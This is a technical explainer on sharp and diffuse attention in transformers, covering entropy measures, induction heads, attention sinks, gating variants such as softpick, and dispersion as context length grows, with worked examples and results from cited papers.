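# Sharp and diffuse attention in transformers, and what each means for interpretability

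## How an attention head spreads its weight

Attention moves information from one word to another in a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each transformer contains many attention heads, and each head divides a fixed total weight among the words so far. Some heads put almost all of it on one word, while others spread it over dozens. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a network computes internally, usually describe a head by the one or two words it gives the most weight. This description fits concentrated heads much better than diffuse ones.

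### The attention formula

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Every layer also contains a feed-forward network (an MLP), but the MLP works on each position separately. Information about the token at position 3 can therefore reach the vector at position 40 only through an attention head.

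For every token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The match between the current token's query and another token's key sets how much weight that other token receives. The value is what the head passes on. Take a current token with query q, and number the tokens up to and including it from 1 to n. The head computes, for each token j,

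logit: eⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

attention weight: aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

and then a single output,

output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where d is the number of entries in a key. The second line is the softmax function. Its weights are all positive and add up to one, and no token with a finite logit ever gets exactly zero. Models that generate text from left to right also apply a mask, which sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity so that nothing flows backwards from the future.

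A final matrix converts the output, and the head adds the result to the current token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates the formula into two parts. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the values and the final matrix determine what information it takes and how it writes that information to the current token's vector. Sharpness depends only on the queries and keys. A head with nearly all its weight on one token outputs something close to that token's value, and a head with even weights outputs an average of the tokens' values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging over positions reduces "effective resolution", and they gave each layer several heads partly to make up for it.

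### Temperature and entropy

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit doesn't change the weights. The ratio between two weights is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 0.2 makes one weight 1.22 times the other. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax. At temperature 0.1, the same gap of 0.2 becomes a gap of 2, which makes one weight 7.4 times the other.

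Suppose five tokens have the logits 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2.

| Temperature | Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.6 |

The ranking of the tokens is identical in both rows. What differs is how much the ranking matters: at temperature 1 the output is close to a plain average of the five values, and at temperature 0.1 it is mostly the first value. (The zeros in the lower row are rounding. The fifth token still has a weight of about 0.0003.)

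The attention formula divides each raw score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, so √d acts as a temperature. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so they divided by 8. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so raw scores tend to grow in magnitude as keys get longer. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish, which makes training hard.

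The entropy in the table is Shannon entropy, H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ), measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have equal weight. For five tokens the maximum is 1.61, so the upper row is very nearly uniform. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of tokens, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. A related count, the participation ratio, is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4.6 and 1.3 for the two rows, so published "effective" counts depend slightly on the formula.

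Entropy figures also depend on whether they are normalized. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) divides each entropy by its maximum, because the tenth token in a text can spread its weight over only ten tokens, while the thousandth can use a thousand. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and can't be compared with an entropy in nats. A head with 50 effective tokens scores 0.94 in a context of 64 tokens and 0.47 in a context of 4,000.

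The result also depends on whether the weights are averaged before or after taking the entropy. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for data tables, warns against averaging the attention weights over many inputs first. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one token in each of fifty texts, at a different position each time. Each row has zero entropy, but the averaged row has an entropy of 3.9 nats, which makes the head look diffuse.

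The effective number needs the same care. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports an average entropy of 2.013 nats and an "effective support" of 11.4 tokens for GPT-2, but the exponential of 2.013 is only 7.5. One would expect a gap in that direction if the exponential were taken before averaging, since a few very diffuse heads pull such an average up.

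### Sharp, sparse and hard

These words should not be used interchangeably, though they often are. Sharp attention concentrates its weight on one or a few tokens. The lower row of the table is sharp, although every token in it has some weight. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole functions. They call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs, however many there are, so taking the maximum of a list is sharp but taking the average is not.

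Sparse attention gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. A head that divides all its weight equally among fifty of a thousand tokens is sparse but not sharp. Softmax cannot produce exact zeros from finite logits, but replacements such as sparsemax can.

Hard attention makes a discrete choice to include or exclude each token. One way to do this is to set the temperature to zero, which puts all the weight on the token with the largest logit. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) use gates instead in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. For each attention edge (the connection from one token position to another within a head), their model samples a 0 or a 1, with a probability that depends on the query and the key, and multiplies the softmax weight by the result. They chose gates because penalising softmax weights alone leaves many small ones, which still let information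 through. Hard attention can still be diffuse, for example when a gated head leaves forty edges open with similar weights.

Engineers also use "sparse attention" to mean a way of saving computation. Comparing every token with every other takes work that grows with the square of the text's length, so many designs limit each token to a window of recent tokens or some other fixed pattern. The designers decide in advance which weights will be zero. Draye and colleagues point out that these rules do not reflect the computations the model has learned. Inside the window, the weights may be as even as they would be without it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) notes that a head in an image model can also attend locally without being sharp, because it can spread its weight over many neighbours.

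### The induction head

The best-known explanation of what a head does concerns the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again. An induction head makes "Okafor" the likely next token. Two heads produce this together, on the simplest account:

1. A head in an earlier layer puts nearly all its weight on the token immediately before the current one. At "Okafor" it therefore records that the preceding token was "Mrs".
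2. In a later layer, the induction head builds the key for "Okafor" from that record. The query at the second "Mrs" matches this key, and "Okafor" gets a high logit and most of the weight.
3. The value from "Okafor" carries the token's identity, and the head's output raises the model's score for "Okafor" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because, before any attention has taken place, the second "Mrs" and "Okafor" share no information to match on.

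*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads in a way that works for large models. The model is shown a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again, so ordinary facts about language don't help it predict the next token. An induction head must put weight on the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely. Researchers usually measure the first property as the average weight on that single token. A head must therefore attend sharply to score high. A head with all its weight on the right token scores 1, while one that splits its weight equally among fifty tokens, including the right one, scores 0.02.

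Olsson and colleagues also proposed that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of large models' ability to learn from earlier text. Their evidence was causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that the strict version, the classic induction route, carries under two percent of attention on ordinary prose. That figure measures weight rather than effect, so the route could still matter a great deal, but the standard account leaves a large amount of attention undescribed.

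*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer with 100 attention heads. Its clearest previous-token head has an entropy of 0.30 nats and puts 88 percent of its weight on the previous token. But only two of the 100 heads are in the paper's "sharp" class, with entropy below 1 nat. Seven have entropy above 4 nats, equivalent to spreading their weight evenly over more than 54 tokens.

A diffuse head is harder than an induction head to explain by naming the token it attends to most. If fifty tokens each have a weight of 0.02, any one token accounts for only 2% of the total. Removing one and sharing its weight equally among the rest changes the output by a fiftieth of the difference between that token's value vector and the mean of the others. The output may depend on a property of the whole group, such as the share of tokens in French, but a list of the fifty tokens doesn't show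 which property matters. Many other sets of fifty tokens would also give nearly the same average.

Draye and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and one head in each to add two-digit numbers. It gets the sums right, but information about each digit ends up scattered across all the positions, and even in a model this small, the attention patterns reveal very little about the method.

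### Testing an explanation

The heads in the "Mrs Okafor" example form a circuit, a small set of model components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced a larger circuit, with 26 heads, in GPT-2 small. It accounts for the model's prediction of "Ana" after a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went out, Tom gave a coat to". Some of its heads, called name-mover heads, copy the right name to the output. Even these are only moderately sharp. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that name-mover heads put an average weight of 0.58 on the name they copy.

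A behaviour can be spread over many heads even when each head concentrates its weight on a few tokens, so a circuit of sharp heads can still be large. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares two families of open models and finds induction scores scattered across many heads in Pythia but concentrated in fewer heads in Qwen2.5.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which components belong in a circuit. They replace a component's activity and watch the output. Zhang and Nanda describe the method in three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activity of its components. Second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". Third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activity overwritten by the stored version. If the answer shifts back towards "Paris", that component matters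 for the answer.

Patching results can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a word, they identified different heads than when they added random noise. Patching a diffuse head's whole output also shows only that the head matters, not which of the fifty tokens it attends to were responsible.

Patching is necessary because even sharp attention weights can mislead on their own. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, two heads in the first layer are about equally selective, but disabling one has almost no effect on the predictions, while disabling the other has the largest effect in the experiment. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons and left every head in place, average attention entropy rose by only 0.17 nats. But one name-mover head put 0.60 of its weight on the wrong name, and accuracy on the name task fell from 94.8 to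 17.7 percent.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. An attention map that highlights one token can easily look convincing without being faithful. If changing what the head takes from that token doesn't change the answer, the map doesn't faithfully explain the answer.

Making attention sharper might therefore help a great deal or hardly at all. Whether it is worth doing depends on whether it makes a model easier to interpret, with smaller circuits and explanations that survive patching. It also depends on whether it makes the model more brittle, so that a small change in the input sends all of a head's weight to the wrong token, or less capable, because some of the averaging was useful.

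## How sharp trained heads are, and the effect of attention sinks

Faumi and Sumanathilaka report an average entropy of 2.013 nats across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, before any pruning. In the same model, 42.1 percent of the attention weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. This makes the entropy hard to interpret, because a head with most of its weight on the first token has low entropy and looks selective, but that token usually contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Researchers call a token that collects weight in this way an attention sink.

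### Early measurements in BERT and GPT-2

Researchers measured attention sinks before they had that name. BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads text in both directions and uses a special separator token to mark where a passage ends. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found that the separator received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Heads processing the separator did not attend broadly over the passage, which suggests that the separator wasn't gathering information about it for other heads to use. Heads with a specific function, such as linking an object to its verb, attended to the separator when that function wasn't needed. The paper also calculated that, from layer 5 on, slightly changing the attention weight on the separator would change BERT's output very little. It tentatively concluded that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply.

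Other heads in BERT were diffuse. Some in the first layer had very high entropy and produced something close to an average of the whole text.

In GPT-2 small, the first token plays the same role. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran the model on 100,000 sentences and found that 57 percent of attention went to the first token. Some heads gave it over 97 percent. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and, before computing entropy, dropped the first token and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. They also excluded positions where the first token had more than 90 percent of the attention, because the small remainder would have had too much influence on the result. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe no such correction, so their 2.013 nats includes the sink.

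The gap between 57 and 42.1 percent for the same model probably comes from the length of the test texts. Short texts raise the average share of attention on the first token, because the token at position 1 can attend only to itself and the token at position 2 can attend only to itself and the first token.

Newer models have sinks too. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that the first token gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. In image models, the sinks are usually patches of plain background.

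### Entropy by layer and by head

Entropy varies widely between layers of the same model. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 1.0 to 1.4 nats for the sharpest layers of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.3 to 2.8 nats for the most diffuse. These correspond to roughly 3 to 4 and 10 to 16 effective tokens, respectively. The first layer is the most diffuse, which fits the early finding in BERT, but later layers show no steady trend. Layers 2 and 3 are among the sharpest, layers 7 to 10 are diffuse again, and layers 13, 14 and 16 are sharp.

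*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), by contrast, examined smaller models trained on abstract puzzles. In the cases it examined, entropy fell with depth in the models that attend over the whole prompt. The study also measured models whose heads attend to only part of the prompt. Those heads have a lower maximum entropy, so the raw values of the two groups can't be compared. The sample was also too small for general conclusions about either design.

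A model's design may determine which of its heads are sharp. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) mapped the entropy of every head in two Qwen3 models of different sizes but with the same number of layers and heads. The two maps looked very similar, while the map of a LLaMA model looked different. The paper attributes the similarity to the shared layout, but the two Qwen3 models presumably also share much of their training data, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

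Heads within a layer also differ. In the LLaMA model, the most diffuse layer had one of the highest scores for uneven behaviour among heads, 1.10, compared with 0.71 to 0.92 in the sharpest layers. An average of 2.8 nats therefore doesn't mean that each head in the layer attends to about sixteen tokens. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found heads whose entropy stays below about 0.00001 nats for every query, so that all tokens but one share less than a millionth of the weight, while the entropy of other heads in the same model varies with the query.

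Some of the best-understood types of attention head tend to have low entropy. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) notes that in models of protein sequences, induction heads and heads that attend at a fixed distance typically have lower entropy than other heads. But low entropy alone doesn't show that a head is one of these types, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink also has low entropy.

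Averaging attention weights before measuring their entropy can hide how sharp the heads are. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the weights of all heads in a layer and then takes the entropy of the result, so a layer of sharp heads looks diffuse if they attend to different tokens. Averaging over texts can have the same effect for a single head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* gives the mathematical reason: entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

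Computing the entropy before averaging avoids that error but still loses information. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in ordinary prose. Averaging its entropy over a mix of the two would make the head look moderately concentrated, which is wrong for both kinds of text.

### Why idle heads attend to the first token

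The usual explanation has three steps:

1. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. If no earlier token matches the query, the head still distributes its full weight. Spreading it evenly would add an average of irrelevant values to the current token's vector.
2. The first token is visible from every later position, and during training its key comes to match almost any query. It therefore gets a high logit by default, and takes most of the weight unless another token matches better.
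3. The first token's value vector shrinks to nearly zero. Weight on it adds almost nothing to the output.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, put this into a formula. Call the sink's weight s. Because the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

output ≈ (1 − s) × (average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one)

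The factor 1 − s works as a gate on the head. At s = 0.99, the head adds one hundredth of its usual output. When a strong match appears, s falls and the output grows. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to exactly zero, the models performed almost as well as before.

Barbero and colleagues described a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that becomes active at apostrophes and attends to the first token everywhere else.

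How the first token gets its high logit depends on the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces a mechanism in models with learned query biases and absolute position embeddings. Other models develop sinks even though they lack at least one component of this mechanism.

Some researchers have concluded that heads with large sinks are redundant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by the average weight it gives the first token, and finds that disabling high-scoring heads has little effect, especially in deeper layers. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle sound and video, finds that disabling some heads with large sinks improves performance, while disabling others clearly harms it. Heads with similar scores appeared in both groups.

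*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. It distinguishes two kinds of sink that look identical in an attention map but can be told apart by the size of their value vectors. A no-op sink has a negligible value vector, so the head is idle. A broadcast sink has a substantial one, and the head copies the same information from it to many positions.

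### A proof that softmax attention needs sinks

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task, so they are not always just a flaw that training happens to produce.

The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. Every sequence begins with a fixed token that has no content. One later token, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. Every token after the first has random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all tokens so far except the first. At every other position it must output zero.

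The theorem for one layer of softmax attention shows that a model with small enough error must put almost all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. Error here means the worst error at any position of any possible input. More exactly, for any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level below which the first token gets at least 1 − ε of the weight at all those non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

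Ran-Milo argues by contradiction, supposing that the head keeps giving an ordinary token a fixed share of its attention weight, say 10 percent, even as the error shrinks towards zero.

- The output at an ordinary position must be nearly zero. Adding tokens to a softmax row can only lower the weights already in it, which lets Ran-Milo reduce the problem to very short sequences, where no other tokens can cancel the contribution. The ordinary token's value must therefore be nearly zero.
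- The same must hold for many possible tokens, including pairs that differ clearly in just one entry of their content.
- At the trigger, the head uses the same values. If both tokens in such a pair have values near zero, swapping one for the other hardly changes the output. But the correct averages differ, so the model must get at least one of them wrong.

The first token escapes this problem. It has no content to report, so its value can be zero at no cost.

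The theorem is weaker for models with several layers. If the trigger comes at position 3 or later, then with high probability at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position, but the theorem doesn't determine which layer. Ran-Milo's experiments are consistent with this. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no weight, while others had strong sinks.

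Replacing softmax with ReLU removes the need for a sink. ReLU attention keeps positive logits, sets negative ones to zero, and divides by the number of tokens after the first. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a head with no positive logits outputs zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token at non-trigger positions. Softmax and ReLU models that Ran-Milo trained on 16-token sequences reached comparable accuracy, but only the softmax models developed sinks.

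The proof makes strong assumptions. Its models have no MLPs, and it requires an output of almost exactly zero for every possible input. A real language model could tolerate a small unwanted output or cancel it in a later layer, so the theorem doesn't show that GPT-2 needs its sinks. It does show that a common job for attention heads leads to sinks however training goes, and it gives a reason to expect that penalizing attention to the first token would only move the sink elsewhere.

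Something similar happens in models that read both images and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that when a sink among the image tokens disappears, its weight goes back to the sink in the text. The answers hardly change, but the attention map changes a lot, which matters for any method that uses the map to crop images or discard tokens. Earlier researchers had treated the weight on image sinks as misplaced and tried to redirect it to the relevant part of the picture.

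### How sinks distort entropy

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 other tokens. Its entropy is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.79 nats

which is 2.2 effective tokens. The head looks sharp. But the first token's value is close to zero, so what the head actually adds to the current token's vector is a weak average of 100 values.

| Head | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Effective tokens without the first |
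|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.1 spread evenly over 100 others | 0.79 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.1 on a single other token | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1 |
| No sink, weight split evenly between two tokens | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |

The heads in the first and last rows have similar entropies but do different things. For any head, the raw entropy is H = h(s) + (1 − s)H′, where s is the share of attention on the sink, h(s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and all other tokens, and H′ is the entropy of the attention over those other tokens after rescaling it to sum to 1. When s is 0.9, differences in H′ therefore appear in H at a tenth of their size.

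Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't help. The diffuse head in the top row can attend to 101 tokens, so its normalised entropy is 0.79 / ln 101, or 0.17, which still looks concentrated. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also defines an entropy over only the k largest weights, but these nearly always include a sink.

Some researchers use low entropy to detect sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a model which puts all its attention on one position has entropy near zero even if that position isn't the first, so the measure also catches sinks that move. Someone else could take the same low entropy as evidence that the heads are precise.

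Faumi and Sumanathilaka's pruned models illustrate the confusion. When they removed 70 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons at random, average attention entropy fell from 2.013 to 1.478 nats. Attention had apparently become sharper, but the first token's share had risen from 42.1 to 55.2 percent. When they removed the 70 percent of heads with the smallest query weights, entropy rose to 3.561 nats and the first token's share fell to 9.8 percent, largely because a head with all its weights set to zero spreads its attention evenly. Ranking the original model and its 12 pruned versions by entropy gives the reverse of ranking them by first-token share, except for one neighbouring pair.

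If all heads in the original GPT-2 were identical, with an entropy of 2.013 nats and 42.1 percent of their attention on the first token, removing the sink would raise the entropy to 2.30 nats, or from 7.5 effective tokens to 10. This modest change is only a rough guide, because the heads differ widely. In heads with over 97 percent of their attention on the first token, the remaining attention could follow almost any pattern.

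The corrected figure can mislead in the other direction. If the sink has a weight of 0.99, the rescaled pattern describes only the remaining 1 percent of the attention, and the head's output may be too small to matter. Vig and Belinkov's 90 percent cut-off avoids this problem but excludes nearly idle heads. A better description of a head gives both the sink's share of the attention and the entropy of the rest, along with a check that the sink's value vector is small.

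### Letting the weights sum to less than one

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, loosening it should reduce them. The simplest change is to add one to the softmax denominator:

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (1 + exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

Softmax-plus-one, which adds one to the softmax denominator, is equivalent to adding an invisible token with a logit of 0 and a value of zero. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens, each with a logit of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each token a weight of 0.25. Softmax-plus-one gives each 0.04, for a total of 0.17. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head learns the invisible token's logit, so it can be higher than 0. With a learned logit of 2, the total weight on the four tokens falls to 0.03.

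Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, go further with a function that can switch a head off completely:

aⱼ = max(exp(eⱼ) − 1, 0) / (|exp(e₁) − 1| + … + |exp(eₙ) − 1|)

A token with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero, so the four tokens in the example all get zero weight. Negative logits still count in the denominator, which keeps the total weight below one and lets the model continue learning from them. When Zuhri and colleagues left negative logits out of the denominator, the weights summed to one again and most of the sinks remained.

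In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the softmax unchanged and multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token's vector. They tested many versions in a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Gate | Average gate value | Share of weight on first token | Perplexity |
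|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate number for each entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same numbers for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values instead of the output | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

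The fall from 46.7 to 4.8 percent is an average over layers, and in layer 21 the share dropped from 83 to 4 percent. The rows support the idle-head explanation, since sinks almost vanish when each head has its own gate that depends on the current token and can get close to zero. A gate that always lets at least half the output through leaves the sink nearly intact.

Removing sinks doesn't account for all of the improvement in perplexity, since even the gate that can't go below 0.5 helped. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra non-linearity a gate adds. They also found that sinks did little harm at familiar text lengths. On a long-context test at 32,000 tokens, dense models scored 79.8 with gates and 79.5 without. After an adjustment that stretched the context to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without.

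Zuhri and colleagues compared several methods in short training runs of a model with 340 million parameters. They counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.3. These made up 34.9 percent of heads with ordinary softmax, 16.4 percent with softmax-plus-one, 8.8 percent with the gpt-oss method, 2.0 percent with gated attention and 0 percent with softpick. These are percentages of heads, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of weight in the table.

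After full training, the softpick model with 340 million parameters was about as good as the softmax version, but the one with 1.8 billion was clearly worse. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, the larger softpick model scored 43.5 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that dead heads, which output practically nothing for at least 95 percent of tokens, are partly responsible. At the end of training, 20.9 percent of heads were dead in the larger softpick model, compared with 9.1 percent in the smaller one. The number was still falling, so longer training might narrow the gap.

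### Whether the maps become easier to read

Zuhri and colleagues describe softpick's attention maps as more legible, and the maps clearly do make it easier to see when a head is idle. In their softmax model, one head in layer 10 attends mostly to the first token in all three sample texts. The corresponding softpick head assigns no weight to any token in one text and attends to a few specific tokens in the other two. Anyone studying the softpick head can therefore go straight to the texts where it is active.

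But their evidence comes from looking at attention maps for three texts. They didn't test whether people explain the heads more accurately, or whether the highlighted tokens cause the output. The smaller model's maps are 99.3 percent zeros, but many of those zeros come from heads that are switched off rather than from selective attention. Some heads in the softpick models still attend to a wide range of tokens.

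In a gated model, an attention map can show a convincing pattern even when the gate multiplies the head's output by almost zero, because the attention weights still sum to one. One therefore has to check the gate as well as the map, whereas in an ordinary model a large sink shows that the head is doing little. Checking is easy when the gate is one number per head, but the version with the lowest first-token share has 128 numbers per head, so different parts of the output can be on or off at the same time.

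The gates help researchers decide which heads to study. Fu and colleagues average each head's gate over many tokens, using 1 − s as the gate in models with sinks. In Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next (which has gated attention), they find that a minority of heads are active much of the time and many are nearly always quiet, even when the sink is eliminated.

Gating doesn't necessarily eliminate every sink. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues tested, it removed the no-op sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding registers, extra tokens meant to take over the role of sinks, only moved the computation elsewhere. A token that receives attention weight from everywhere in a gated image model may therefore be carrying information that the other tokens use.

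## Temperature, context length and the loss of sharpness

A softmax head can lose sharpness simply because the text gets longer. Every token with a finite logit gets some weight, so each added token reduces the weight on all the others. If the logits stay within a fixed range, the weight on any single token falls towards zero as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion and prove it for a single head.

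### The largest weight a head can give

Suppose a head attends to n tokens at temperature t, and all its logits lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M. Call the difference δ = M − m the spread. With every logit divided by t, the numerator of the softmax formula is at most exp(M/t), and the denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m/t). The weight on token k therefore satisfies

aₖ ≤ exp(M/t) / (n · exp(m/t)) = exp(δ/t) / n

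Swapping the two bounds shows that no weight can be smaller than exp(−δ/t) / n. If the spread δ and the temperature t are fixed, every weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. The entropy must also be at least ln n − δ/t, so the effective number of tokens is at least n / exp(δ/t) and has to grow with the text.

This argument needs bounded logits. Veličković and colleagues prove that the logits are bounded in any transformer that meets four conditions:

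- The input vectors come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary.
- Each layer is a continuous feed-forward function or softmax attention.
- Each head attends to the whole text.
- The temperature is above zero and doesn't change with length.

A finite set of vectors fits inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous function maps that region to another closed, bounded region, and attention only takes weighted averages, which stay within the region that the values span. The queries and keys are therefore bounded after any number of layers, and so are their dot products. For any threshold above zero, there is a text length at which every attention weight in a given head is below it.

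A head can avoid dispersion if one of the conditions for it fails. A head with a fixed window attends to a limited number of tokens. Entmax can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, and sigmoid attention doesn't require the weights to sum to one. Lowering the temperature as the text gets longer also works, and several large models do something like this.

### The limit in Gemma

The length at which dispersion starts to matter depends on the spread, so the theorem doesn't give it. Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across its heads, averaging 5.69. The table shows the largest possible weight for these spreads at temperature 1. It uses a slightly tighter limit, exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1), which never exceeds 1.

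| Head in Gemma 2B | Spread | Largest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Largest possible weight, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest spread | 2.28 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Average spread | 5.69 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Largest spread | 14.78 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

A token reaches this limit only if all the other tokens share the lowest logit, so actual weights are usually smaller. The last column also assumes that the spread stays the same in longer texts.

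At 4,000 tokens, a head with the average spread can put at most 7 percent of its weight on any one token, and it has at least 13 effective tokens. A head one standard deviation above the average can put at most 36 percent on one token. But the head with the largest spread could still put half its weight on one token in a text of 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B, the largest spread was 32.74, which would allow the same in a text of more than 100 trillion tokens. Dispersion therefore rules out sharp attention for many heads at ordinary lengths but makes no practical difference to others.

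Attention sinks probably make the limit stricter than it looks. In a head with a sink, the first token often has the highest logit. Much of the spread in logits may then separate the sink from the other tokens, which leaves a narrower range for distinguishing those tokens from one another.

Models could in principle avoid the problem by learning larger logit spreads, but this requires larger query and key weights, which can make training unstable. Veličković and colleagues suggest that training keeps spreads moderate because noise in the training labels discourages very large weights, and because a head that is already sharp on its training data gets almost no gradient to push the other logits lower.

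### Finding the largest of many items

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and predict one of its features. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items, then tested it on larger sets with the same distribution of values. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Items in the set | Accuracy, ordinary softmax | Accuracy, adaptive temperature |
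|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The head attended sharply to the largest item in sets of the sizes used in training, but its weights flattened as the sets grew. This dispersion is probably not the only cause of the errors. A set of 16,384 random values has many close to the maximum, so the head is also more likely to give the wrong item the highest logit. In that case, setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the wrong item.

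Adaptive temperature is a more cautious correction, and it leaves the trained weights unchanged:

1. The head computes its ordinary attention weights and their entropy H.
2. A formula converts the entropy into a temperature: t = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴).
3. If t is below 1, the head divides its logits by t and applies softmax again. Otherwise it keeps the original weights.

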